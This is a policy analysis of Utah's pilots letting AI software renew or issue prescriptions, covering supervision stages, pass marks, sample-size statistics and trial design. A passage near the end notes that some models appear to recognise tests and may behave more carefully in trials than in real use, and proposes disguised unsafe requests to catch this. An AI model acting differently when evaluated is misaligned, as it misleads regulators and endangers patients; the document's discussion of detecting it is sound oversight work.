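The agreement reduces supervision in three stages. Licensed physicians approve every renewal in advance for the first 250 patients. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and physicians review all of them afterwards. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a separate analysis of escalated cases every quarter.

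In the middle stage of the signed agreement, a doctor would still look at every renewal, but afterwards rather than in advance. Some press accounts leave this stage out. Dinsmore describes a direct move from advance approval to a random sample of about 10%, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also describes the second stage as a 10% sample.

The agreement's section on benchmarks lists things to measure but sets no pass marks. The first stage measures the share of requests the software approves, how often physicians agree with it, and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy. Later stages add how often patients and pharmacists ask for a human, customer satisfaction, and speed. Some of these would be poor measures of safety even with a pass mark, because software that approved every request would score well on approval rate and speed.

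The state has since changed the rule for leaving the first stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the original rule required 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of drugs now needs 250 of its own before it can advance. This is a clear improvement because, under the old rule, most of the 250 might have been for blood pressure and cholesterol, and the software could then have started renewing blood thinners on its own after doctors had checked only a handful of those renewals. The formulary sorts its drugs into about nine classes. If those are the groups, doctors must approve at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list can advance.

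But 250 still measures only how much the software has done, not how well. The office also has to approve each move, so it can hold back a product with poor results. It hasn't committed to a definition of poor results, which leaves it free to respond to something unexpected but also makes it easier for a company to argue that 91% is good enough.

### Stricter terms for later companies

Utah's agreement with Legion Health does set pass marks. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) reported in April that Legion could renew prescriptions for a narrow set of psychiatric drugs. In October the state approved Nolla Health to diagnose acne and write first prescriptions for it, which neither Doctronic nor Legion may do.

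| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewals of about 190 common drugs | Renewals of psychiatric drugs | First prescriptions and refills of acne creams and gels |
| Doctors approve in advance | 250 prescriptions in each drug group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Doctors review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | 500 patients, reviewed daily |
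| Later checks | 5–10% each month | Random monthly sample | Weekly sample |
| Pass mark | None | Above 98% agreement, then above 99% | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

Legion's software may renew prescriptions for drugs such as SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, but not for benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. It must hand the patient over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. Its agreement with the reviewing physician must exceed 98% over the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. Over the next 1,000 requests, at most nine are allowed.

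Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month, as Bruce reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A patient sends photographs of her face and answers set questions, and the software chooses from treatments the company has approved in advance, such as tretinoin or azelaic acid. It can't prescribe tablets, and it must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. These rules are the hard stops in the table.

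The 95% figure is lower than Legion's even though Nolla's software has more to decide. This is defensible because two dermatologists may choose different creams for the same face, and most wrong creams cause irritation at worst. The absolute rule for hard stops is the more important protection. Under this rule, a program that agreed with doctors about 99 patients in 100 but gave tretinoin to the one who was pregnant would fail. But the rule is a weak test if only a few of the first 100 patients have a condition that should trigger a stop.

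Published accounts of Nolla's supervision also differ. The patient numbers and review schedule in the table come from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), which describes one physician approving each early prescription. In its description of its new-treatment pilots, the AI office requires two physicians. It also requires good results across "hundreds of cases" before the software can act first, which is hard to reconcile with an opening stage of 100 patients unless many of them need several prescriptions. In the final stage, doctors must check at least 10% of cases each month.

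Nolla says licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases before the pilot, which is just above the 95% pass mark. If the true rate is 96%, the software would still score below 95% by chance in about a fifth of samples of 100 cases.

Nolla's contract improves on Doctronic's in several ways. Doctronic's 12 months began on the day of signature, about ten weeks before the state announced the pilot. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Nolla's begin when patients can use the product, so delays before launch don't shorten the trial. The contract also provides for outside auditors to examine anonymised records, and bars Nolla from selling patients' data or using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm.

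The state approved two more companies at about the same time. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design exercise plans for women who need pelvic floor therapy. Neither had started by 8 October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. All three new pilots could eventually provide care without human review, as Vaidya reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026).

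### Complaints about the first pilot

The health law scholar Michelle Mello criticised the Doctronic pilot in JAMA Health Forum in March 2026. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she objected that there was little evidence about the software before launch, that nobody had planned an independent evaluation or promised to publish Doctronic's own, and that the company's terms of service disclaimed liability. She also worried that patients would lose a useful visit, because doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to bring people in and check on other problems.

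She was right about the evidence. Doctronic's 99.2% agreement figure came from the company's own study of 500 online urgent-care visits. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, and deciding what to do about a sore throat is a different task from noticing that a drug a patient has taken for six years has begun to damage their kidneys.

Mello also warned about "scope creep", according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Once a product is in use, its maker may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it faced at first. Doctronic's agreement lets the office's director amend the company's plan in writing after consulting the licensing division. Co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that he hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes, once the system has proved safe.

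In a letter of 21 April, the Utah Department of Commerce refused to suspend the pilot, reminded the medical licensing board that its role is advisory, and complained that members had acted outside a public meeting. It also invited the members to examine the pilot's data and comment on future proposals. The state's main defence was that a doctor was approving every renewal, which was a good reason not to stop the first stage. For the later stages, the state could only promise that the software would have to show consistent safety before advancing, and the agreement contained no number that did much to strengthen that promise.

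Relations have since improved. The board and the office have a joint working group, which now sees proposals before approval. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, lists Mello as a member of the office's advisory group.

### The May memorandum

On 6 May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's medical records. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that Surescripts can show which drugs a patient has collected, while her doctor's records may also contain test results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses or a recent pregnancy, which she may not think to mention.

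The office set out three options:

- Doctronic could renew a drug only if it obtained the patient's records or she agreed to a free video appointment.
- Doctronic would recommend one of these, and record the reason if she declined.
- Nothing would change.

The office recommended the second option. It argued that doctors often renew prescriptions without full records, as do pharmacists, who can give emergency refills in Utah, so a strict rule would hold software to a higher standard than people. The rule would also exclude some of the people the service could help most, since an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

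The memorandum acknowledges a weakness in its first argument. Doctronic has only the patient's answers and the pharmacy record, while a doctor in an emergency department can examine her and a local pharmacist may remember her. The memorandum also concedes that missing information matters most in treating long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

It replies that the formulary already excludes the drugs for which records matter most, including any that need routine laboratory monitoring. This isn't convincing, because the formulary includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memorandum itself notes that kidney tests are relevant, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust according to blood tests. For drugs like these, the office could have required a recent test result without requiring the whole record.

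The memorandum proposes something similar for a few other drugs. Before every renewal, a patient taking the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, or the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, would answer questions about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned surgery. Any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. The patient would also need up-to-date laboratory results, a physician visit after about 90 days and a physician's review twice a year after that.

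Other proposals would stop the software from renewing short courses of steroids and require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic. The office also wanted to remove flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat, and the other drugs in its class.

The state has since removed flecainide from the formulary, along with butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills. Its published list of contract changes doesn't include the new checks for blood thinners, although its slides mention clearer procedures for "certain drugs" and better requirements for records and continuity of care.

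Outside clinicians reviewed the formulary before launch and persuaded Doctronic to drop several drugs, but flecainide and butalbital stayed on the list. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards then publicly raised concerns about several of the remaining drugs. Utah can fairly claim that its system corrected a mistake within months, which would have taken longer if the formulary had been part of a statute. Utah could also have avoided some of the trouble by showing the boards the list before launch.

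### What the first five months showed

In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations and wanted more information about the other 9%, such as a laboratory result. They thought 69% of the escalations were appropriate and 31% were overly cautious.

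At these rates, 1,000 requests would lead to 720 recommendations to renew, and a doctor would question about 65 of them. The other 280 requests would be escalated, and about 87 of those patients would wait for a doctor they probably didn't need.

The 91% would be far too low for Legion, whose software must exceed 98% at the same stage. It is also well below the 99.2% in Doctronic's study, though the two figures measure different things. Part of the gap may come from doctors who ask for tests that other doctors would consider unnecessary. A second physician reviewed the disputed renewals and usually disagreed with the first's request for more information. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases.

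That 97% overstates how often physicians agree with the software, because the second physician apparently saw only the cases the first had questioned. Her opinion could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If she had also reviewed the renewals the first physician accepted, she would probably have questioned some of those. The office told the medical board that clinicians agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. To test this properly, two doctors would have to review the same random set of requests without seeing each other's answers.

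The reviewing doctors also worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a fainting spell and the software didn't ask, the doctor could agree with a dangerous renewal and the case would count as a success.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents in an update issued about three months after launch, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the possible harm in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at worst. An outside team that deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office concluded that the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely. These findings are reassuring about software backed by a doctor, but much less so about the later stages, because the doctor may have prevented serious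 incidents.

Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more drugs where doctors found it too cautious. If the system eliminated every unnecessary escalation, it would renew about 81% of requests instead of 72%. But the additional cases would be borderline ones, where mistakes are most likely, and the earlier results would no longer describe the software in use. The office told TechTarget's readers, through its data sheet, that it isn't "rushing to see that happen". A firmer rule would restart the first stage for the affected drugs after any such change.

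Utah has at least partly addressed Mello's complaint about independent evaluation. It has begun an outside review of Doctronic's data, and on 5 October it announced outside evaluators for its health pilots, as Stevens reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026). It has also signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test AI tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

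### After twelve months

Doctronic was still in the first stage seven months into the programme, according to Fierce Healthcare. Its 12-month term was due to end on 24 October 2026. That month the office said it still had to decide on any continuation, and it doesn't appear to have announced an extension since. It also doesn't appear to have announced that any group of drugs has moved to the second stage.

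Utah was right not to hurry, given an agreement rate of 91%. But the first stage of the trial needed a waiver least, because a doctor who signs a renewal drafted by software is doing something close to ordinary practice. If the pilot ended there, the legislature would have learned little about software that acts alone. Under the new rule on drug groups, the office could let the software renew antihistamines or cholesterol drugs without advance approval, while doctors continued to approve everything riskier.

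The state also has little evidence of benefit so far. The office has heard that patients like using the service at any hour and in several languages, and Pavelle says many return for a second or third prescription. Neither report shows that patients take their medicine more reliably. The agreement doesn't provide for a control group, and the May memorandum acknowledges that people who choose the service may differ from other patients in unknown ways. If more people applied than the pilot could take, the state could choose among them at random and compare how many days those admitted and those turned away went without their drugs.

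The office has asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. Its slides list four permanent systems that Utah might adopt: software working under a physician's oversight, licences granted after a digital residency, formal clinical trials, and monitoring throughout a product's life. Doctronic's results so far are relevant mainly to the first.

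## How low an error rate, and compared with whom

People who agree on how often a program makes mistakes can still disagree about whether to allow it, because they are comparing it with different things. Utah compares prescribing software with the doctor who reviews its decisions. Bergman's group uses the median exam candidate as its benchmark, and Cicero's bill uses a prudent provider. Doctronic's founders prefer to compare prescribing software with what happens when a patient runs out of tablets.

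### Four comparators

Suppose 1,000 people in a rural county ask to renew their prescriptions for metformin, a diabetes drug. The drug is no longer safe for 100 of them because their kidneys have deteriorated. A panel of specialists identifies these 100 from full records and fresh blood tests, and its findings serve as an expert reference standard. The AI system stops 88 of the 100 unsafe renewals. The county's doctors, reviewing the same requests under normal working conditions, stop 84 on average, and the best of them stops 96.

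The software passes if the law requires it to match the average clinician, but not if it has to match the best one. Neither the software nor the county's average doctor would pass if the law required them to catch 90% of the cases in the reference standard.

It is harder to compare the software with the care that patients would otherwise get, which may be no care at all. If the next appointment is six weeks away and nobody renews prescriptions in the meantime, there are no decisions to mark right or wrong. The comparison therefore has to measure patients' health, for example their blood sugar and hospital admissions. Counting only unsafe renewals would make the software, with its 12 mistakes, look worse than no care, even though 900 people would otherwise spend six weeks without a drug they need.

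Investigators need a reference standard to measure how often anyone is right, but it is less suitable as a pass mark because ordinary doctors may fall far short of it, as the ophthalmologists did in the studies that IDx-DR's developers cited. The sensible comparator for the pass mark is the average clinician who would otherwise handle the request, because patients give up that clinician's judgement when they use the software. Requiring software to match the best local doctor would deny it to people who have no chance of seeing that doctor.

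Software that is as good as the average doctor overall could still be much worse for one group, such as people who describe their symptoms in a second language. A statute should therefore require separate results for the groups where performance is most likely to differ.

The comparison also depends on which references and tools the doctors can use. In Microsoft's study of very hard cases, the doctors scored 22% from memory and 36% with textbooks and online references, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The references cut the software's lead from 61 percentage points to 47. A trial of prescription software should give doctors whatever they use at work, including the computer system that warns them about drug interactions.

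### Agreement and accuracy

The agreement rate doesn't show who was right when the software and the reviewing doctor disagree. Suppose a program never makes a mistake and its reviewers make one in 3% of cases. The program will agree with them 97% of the time and will probably fail Legion's 98% mark, while a program that copied all the reviewers' mistakes would score 100%.

An agreement rate also counts a trivial difference and a dangerous one equally. Two programs could each disagree with the doctor on four of 250 psychiatric renewals and score 98.4%, enough to pass Legion's first stage. One might have given 90 days' supply where the doctor would have given 30, while the other renewed antidepressants for four patients who were becoming manic, even though the drugs can make mania worse. Legion's contract requires its software to escalate signs of mania, so the state would have grounds to act,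 but it couldn't detect the problem from the agreement rate alone.

The rate also depends on whether investigators compare diagnoses or treatments. A doctor may think a patient has flu while the software suspects Covid, and both may recommend rest and fluids. Many urgent-care complaints lead to the same advice whatever the cause, which may partly explain Doctronic's 99.2%.

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), a comparison on 150 cases, reports how often each diagnosis matched the reference and, separately, how physician reviewers judged the tests and the first treatment. Utah could similarly ask independent clinicians to examine every case where the software and the doctor disagree, without telling them which decision came from the software. They should also examine a random sample of the cases where the two agree, because both can be wrong.

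### Weighing errors by harm

Microsoft's researchers graded diagnoses partly by their consequences. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes a five-point scale. A diagnosis scores 4 if it lacks a detail but the patient's treatment would be largely the same, 3 if it contains a major error that would change the tests or the outlook, and 1 if following it would probably lead to harmful care.

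Only a 4 or a 5 counted as correct, so a 3 and a 1 count equally as errors in the headline accuracy, although a regulator would care a great deal about the difference.

Severity weighting accounts for how serious each kind of error is by giving it a number of points. Suppose that in 1,000 renewals program A wrongly delays 30 patients and makes one dangerous renewal, while program B wrongly delays five and makes three dangerous renewals. A makes 31 errors and B makes only eight. But if one dangerous renewal counts as much as 20 delays, A scores 50 points and B scores 65, so A is the safer program. A is safer whenever a dangerous renewal counts as more than 12.5 delays.

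Reasonable people could choose five or 50 instead of 20, since no experiment can determine how many inconvenienced patients equal one injured patient. A company that chose the weight after seeing its results could pick whichever made its product look better, so the regulator should set the weight before the trial. A single total could also let thousands of timely renewals offset a death, so a statute needs a separate limit on serious errors, like the rule that Nolla's software may not miss any hard stops.

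A developer can truthfully advertise very different accuracy rates for the same program, depending on what is measured. In *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), a program called AI Doctor got the diagnosis right in 91% of 254 synthetic cases and the treatment right in 54%. It passed the check for critical conditions in all but one case, or 99.6%.

The NOHARM benchmark focuses on the most serious mistakes. It uses 100 real cases in which primary care doctors asked specialists for advice, and experts rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. The benchmark counts harm from omissions as well as from wrong actions. Across 31 language models, the recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, according to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a commentary in Nature Medicine.

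NOHARM dates from 2025, and today's best models are probably much safer than the worst of those 31. But the models' safety correlated only moderately with their scores on other AI and medical benchmarks, which supports Liam McCoy's argument against relying on adapted board exams.

### What 250 cases can show

The Utah Department of Commerce lets Legion's software disagree with its doctors at most four times in the first 250 requests and nine times in the next 1,000. Luck has a large effect on samples of this size. The table shows a program's chance of passing each stage, depending on how often it would agree with doctors in the long run.

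| True agreement rate | Passes the first 250 | Passes the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 13% | Almost never |
| 98% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% |

A program with a true rate of 97%, one point below the mark, has about a one in eight chance of passing the stage in which a doctor approves every renewal in advance. It would almost certainly fail the next stage, but in that stage prescriptions go to the pharmacy before a doctor sees them. On average, it would take about 330 requests to reach the tenth disagreement, at which point the program could no longer pass.

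Utah could instead allow only one disagreement in the first 250 cases. A program with a true agreement rate of 98% would then fail 96% of the time, but one with a rate of 99% would fail 71% of the time. Utah would need to test more cases to reliably fail the first program and pass the second.

Ruling out serious errors takes far more cases, because such errors are rare. If software makes a serious error in 1.2% of requests, the chance of seeing none in 250 requests is 0.988 to the power of 250, or about 5%. So if a test of 250 requests finds no serious errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate is about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three: after *n* cases with no serious errors, the upper limit is about 3 divided by *n*.

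If Legion handled all 1,250 reviewed requests without a serious error, the upper limit on its rate of serious errors would be 0.24%, or 240 in 100,000 renewals. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases with no serious errors, or about 47,000 with one. No pilot is likely to be that large, so the rarest errors will be found only through monitoring after launch.

Doctronic's long formulary leaves even less evidence for each drug. The original rule would have spread 250 patients across about 190 drugs, an average of 1.3 cases per drug. The newer rule of 250 renewals for each group of drugs raises the average to about 12. Even if doctors find no errors in a drug's 12 cases, its true error rate could be as high as 22%. Most cases will also involve common drugs, so doctors may never check a renewal of some rarer ones.

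It might be better to group requests by the mistake the software could make. Lisinopril and the acne cream tretinoin treat unrelated conditions, but software that prescribes either has to find out whether the patient is pregnant. Before launch, a regulator could test the software with several hundred invented requests from pregnant patients who mention their pregnancy only if asked.

Invented requests would also provide enough unsafe requests to test whether the software stops them. If one request in ten is unsafe, a stage of 250 contains about 25 unsafe ones, and the other 225 only show how often the software delays people unnecessarily. Software that stopped all 25 might still miss as many as 11% of unsafe requests in the long run.

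### How large a trial would have to be

To show that software is about as safe as doctors, investigators have to measure both error rates. Suppose doctors make the wrong decision on 2% of renewal requests, and the state sets a non-inferiority margin of one percentage point.

Investigators usually accept a 2.5% chance of passing software that is worse by the whole margin, and want at least an 80% chance of passing software that is exactly as good as the doctors. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal distribution. The number of requests needed in each group is:

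*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 3,080

A one-point margin is less strict than it sounds, because software that made 50% more errors than the doctors would be exactly at the limit. A half-point margin would require four times as many requests, about 12,300 in each group.

The trial can be much smaller if the software makes fewer errors than the doctors. If its true error rate is 1%, half the doctors' rate, about 580 requests in each group are enough for the one-point margin and about 1,030 for the half-point margin. Companies that believe their software is clearly safer than doctors therefore have less reason to object to a strict margin than companies that expect theirs only to match doctors.

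Investigators could also give the same requests to the software and a doctor, and let only the doctor's decisions take effect. If the two make mistakes independently, this would take about 3,080 requests in total instead of 3,080 for each, and fewer if they tend to make the same mistakes. Testing nine groups of drugs separately would take about 28,000 requests. That is a lot for a pilot, but Doctronic expected tens of thousands of patients in its first year, so it would be reasonable to ask for evidence on that scale.

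All of this depends on the assumed 2%, and doctors' measured error rates on other clinical tasks vary widely. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists a study by Liévin and colleagues in which 28% of primary care doctors' first-visit plans were not appropriate. In another, by Ferber and colleagues, doctors misdiagnosed 22% of simulated emergency patients and requested 38% of the relevant procedures.

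Those tasks are harder than renewing a blood-pressure drug, so the figures can't be used to estimate doctors' error rate on renewals. Utah's results don't measure that rate directly either, because the two doctors who looked at each of Doctronic's disputed renewals usually disagreed with each other. If doctors actually make wrong decisions 0.5% of the time instead of 2%, a one-point margin would let software make three times as many errors as they do. The state should measure the doctors' rate before it chooses the margin.

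### How AI compares with doctors so far

AI systems now do better than individual doctors in most published comparisons, though nearly all of these use simulated patients. In Microsoft's study, a doctor or the software starts with a two- or three-sentence summary and has to request every other finding from a language model called the gatekeeper, which has the full case file. If a test result isn't in the file, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible one.

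MAI-DxO scored 83% on the 304 very hard cases. EconoTimes reports that it also scored 80% on a separate set of more typical emergency cases, on which doctors scored 47%. The emergency cases are more useful evidence for a statute because they are closer to generalists' everyday work.

The gatekeeper gives much better information than most patients do. Nori and colleagues explain that it answers questions about the patient's history in clinical language. A real patient might say he has no kidney problems because nobody has told him the results of his last blood test. The study therefore shows that the software is very good at choosing questions and interpreting the answers, but does not show that it can cope with wrong answers.

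In Liévin and colleagues' study, a Google system and doctors talked to actors playing patients in 100 scenarios, each with several visits. 95% of the system's first-visit plans were appropriate, against 72% of the doctors'. The doctors had to type in an unfamiliar chat window, which probably held some of them back. In Ferber and colleagues' simulation, built from real hospital records, AI diagnosed 88% of cases correctly and doctors 78%.

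Doctors did better in a test closer to an ordinary video appointment. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) reports on 120 telehealth encounters, split evenly into four groups. Primary care doctors scored 84% for their lists of possible diagnoses and 90% for their treatment plans, while the AI co-clinician system scored 73% and 82%. With only 30 encounters in each group, chance could explain these differences. But some of the largest gaps were in how thoroughly the doctors and the software asked about past illnesses and other symptoms. This matters especially for renewals, because the software depends on what it finds out.

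There is less evidence from real patients. Brodeur and colleagues gave an OpenAI model, o1, the records of 76 emergency patients and asked for a second opinion. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that the model's diagnosis was exact or very close for 67.1% of the patients (51) and the doctor's for 55.3% (42). The gap might easily have been smaller with another 76 patients. But o1 is now an old model, and its successors would probably do better.

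Google has gone further by letting its AMIE chatbot talk to patients before their urgent care appointments. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group. By the rule of three, no safety stops in 98 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

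*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) also reports doctors' ratings of how the chat affected the appointment. Doctors considered the chat somewhat harmful in one of 44 ratings and very harmful in none. In 25, they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did, which suggests that the chats often turned up something useful.

But the doctors still wrote better treatment plans than AMIE, according to *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits* (Yesil, 2026). Liévin and colleagues found the opposite with actors. The doctors in the clinic had an advantage over AMIE because they saw the patients after the chat. But autonomous software would have the same disadvantage in real use, so a fair test shouldn't remove it.

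### Whether software behaves in use as it did in the test

Good results may not carry over to the clinic, for fairly ordinary reasons. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) warns that a model that scores highly on one isolated skill may fail when it has to use other software, keep track of long records or handle a case over many exchanges. Renewal software has to do all three. It also has to revise its conclusions when the facts conflict, for instance when a patient says she takes her tablets every day but the pharmacy record shows that she last collected them five months ago. Models that do extremely well on multiple-choice questions can still be poor at this, according to the Nature Medicine commentary.

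A model may also have been trained on the test's answers. A famous journal published Microsoft's hard cases between 2017 and 2025, so some were probably in the models' training data. The researchers set aside the 56 most recent cases during development to check for this. A state could avoid the problem by testing models on recent requests from its own clinics, which no developer has seen.

Updates can change the results too. On the hard cases, GPT-5 scored 78.9% by itself and the newer GPT-5.5 only 72%, according to Сизов's *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (2026), a report in Ukrainian. With Microsoft's software coordinating it, GPT-5.5 reached almost 87%. Replacing one model with the other could make a product better or worse depending on the rest of the product, and a regulator would have to repeat the test to find out which.

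Some current models also show signs of recognising when someone is testing them. If a model were more careful in a trial than in ordinary use, its error rate in the trial would be misleadingly low. Published cases are especially easy to recognise as tests, because they read like textbook exercises and nearly every detail matters. Real requests contain spelling mistakes, irrelevant complaints and questions about the price.

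Staged pilots could give the software a similar clue. If companies initially tell it that a physician will approve each renewal, and later leave this out of its instructions, the results from the first stage may not apply to the last. Utah could require companies to give the software the same information at every stage.

The state could also send invented unsafe requests, written to look real, through the live service and have the pharmacy cancel any resulting prescriptions. If the software stopped 95% of unsafe requests in its entry test but only 85% of the disguised ones, the regulator should judge it by the 85%, whether the software had detected that it was being tested or the entry test was simply too easy.

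### Evidence that would settle the dispute

*Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) calls for tests at independent institutions, comparisons with current practice, results for subgroups and "prospective silent deployment", in which software makes decisions about new patients without affecting their care. Microsoft plans a test similar to silent deployment at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients would talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers would compare its assessments with doctors' independent ones. EconoTimes reports that the company hasn't given a start date.

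A state could run a similar trial for prescription renewals. The software and a doctor would each decide the same requests, about 3,080 for each group of drugs, and only the doctor's decision would take effect. Specialists with complete records would then grade both decisions without knowing which was the software's, using a severity scale the regulator had set in advance.

A random sample of the patients should also come in for an examination and blood tests. Utah's medical board argues that a renewal is a chance to notice things the patient hasn't mentioned, and these visits would show how often there is something to notice. If they regularly uncovered dangers that the software missed but the doctor working from a screen caught, the board would have a strong case for keeping the doctor's approval. If both missed them, a compulsory yearly visit would protect patients better than that approval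 does.

To test the argument about access, researchers should randomly assign patients to the software or the usual wait, as Utah could if a pilot had more applicants than places, but include only patients who can't get a timely appointment. They should count emergency visits and serious side effects as well as days without medicine. If the software proved less accurate than the county's doctors but still left these patients healthier, a lower standard for them alone would be reasonable.

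## Pharmacist prescribing and the use of scope limits

A legislature might hope to avoid the time and expense of a trial of about 3,080 requests for each group of drugs by limiting software to simple tasks. A program that can only renew cholesterol drugs never has to choose a cancer treatment, but some of the people who ask it for a renewal will have a more serious problem that a person or a program has to notice.

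Pharmacist prescribing is the best evidence of how far a narrow scope can replace full clinical judgement. Pharmacists know a great deal about drugs but have less training in diagnosis than doctors, and several legislatures have widened their authority in steps recorded in statute.

### From emergency refills to independent prescribing

The most limited permission is the emergency refill, for a patient who has run out of a drug and whose doctor isn't promptly available. Utah Code's *Emergency refills* (2019) let a pharmacist supply at most three days' worth. The current Utah Code allows up to 30 days' worth, or the quantity last dispensed if that is smaller. The patient must already be using the drug, which can't be a controlled substance. The pharmacy must have the prescription on file, and the prescription must have run out of refills or expired within the past 30 days. A pharmacy can provide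 only one emergency refill for each prescription, and the pharmacist must tell the prescriber.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites pharmacists' power to give emergency refills under rule R156-17b-612 as a precedent for Doctronic. Most other states have a similar rule, and under all of these rules the pharmacist works from the pharmacy's records without seeing the patient's medical file. But the pharmacists' power is much narrower than Doctronic's. An emergency refill keeps a patient supplied until her doctor is back, whereas Doctronic can renew a drug for 90 days whether or not her doctor is available, and she can return for another renewal afterwards.

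Statewide protocols give pharmacists more freedom. A state agency publishes instructions that any qualified pharmacist may follow but can't vary (Adams, 2020, *Pharmacist Prescriptive Authority*). England's Pharmacy First scheme, which began in January 2024, works similarly. It started with seven conditions: sinusitis, sore throat, earache, infected insect bites, impetigo, shingles and uncomplicated urinary infections in women. Each has a fixed pathway that determines whom the pharmacist may treat and with what. The pathway for urinary infections covers women aged 16 to 64, so a man with the same symptoms has to see someone else.

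Under a collaborative practice agreement, a physician decides which drugs a pharmacist may start or change, and in what circumstances. By 2020, 49 states allowed these agreements. They are less common in high-street pharmacies than in hospitals, partly because the physician may see the pharmacist as a competitor.

An independent prescriber needs no such partner. Alberta, the first Canadian province to allow independent prescribing by pharmacists, separates two kinds of authority (Broughel, Haunschild and Yatsyshina, 2020, *Reforming the Practice of Pharmacy*). Any pharmacist there who has taken a short course can adapt a doctor's prescription, for example by changing the dose. To start a patient on a drug, she must first prove her competence and obtain additional authorisation. Alberta thus assesses the individual pharmacist, whereas England limits the conditions pharmacists can treat. Idaho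 began with the English approach but now trusts pharmacists to judge their own competence.

### Idaho's four tests

Idaho's legislature spent six years adding drugs one at a time. It let pharmacists prescribe vaccines and fluoride supplements in 2011, the overdose antidote naloxone in 2015, adrenaline injectors in 2016 and drugs to help people stop smoking in 2017. During the hearing on the last of these, legislators complained about having to pass a separate bill for every type of drug. Later that year they replaced the list with general tests. As the Idaho Code (2021) later set them out, a pharmacist could prescribe for conditions that met any one of the four:

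- The condition does not require a new diagnosis.
- It is minor and generally self-limiting, which means that it usually clears up by itself.
- It has a test that guides the diagnosis or the clinical decision and is "waived" under federal laboratory law. Waived tests are simple and low-risk, such as those for strep throat and flu.
- In the pharmacist's professional judgement, it threatens the patient's health or safety unless she gets the drug immediately. The pharmacist may then supply only enough to last until she can see another provider.

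At first the Board of Pharmacy also had to approve each category of drugs. It approved more than 20, which took effect in July 2018. In 2019 the legislature dropped this requirement, so pharmacists could prescribe anything that passed one of the tests unless a law or rule prohibited it.

The AMA asked the governor to veto the 2019 bill, warning that pharmacists could prescribe for cancer, bipolar disorder and diabetes "regardless of the severity or complexity of the patient's condition". The warning was reasonable given the wording of the first test. A woman whose psychiatrist diagnosed bipolar disorder ten years ago doesn't need a new diagnosis, so her condition passes the test however ill she is.

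The rules that accompanied the four tests restrained pharmacists more than the tests themselves did. Pharmacists could treat only conditions they were educated to treat. They had to follow an assessment protocol based on current guidelines, refer patients whose problems they weren't able to treat, and notify the patient's primary care provider. Under the board's template for flu, pharmacists are to refer anyone whose blood oxygen is below 90%. Adams points out that a pharmacy that can't measure blood oxygen therefore shouldn't treat flu.

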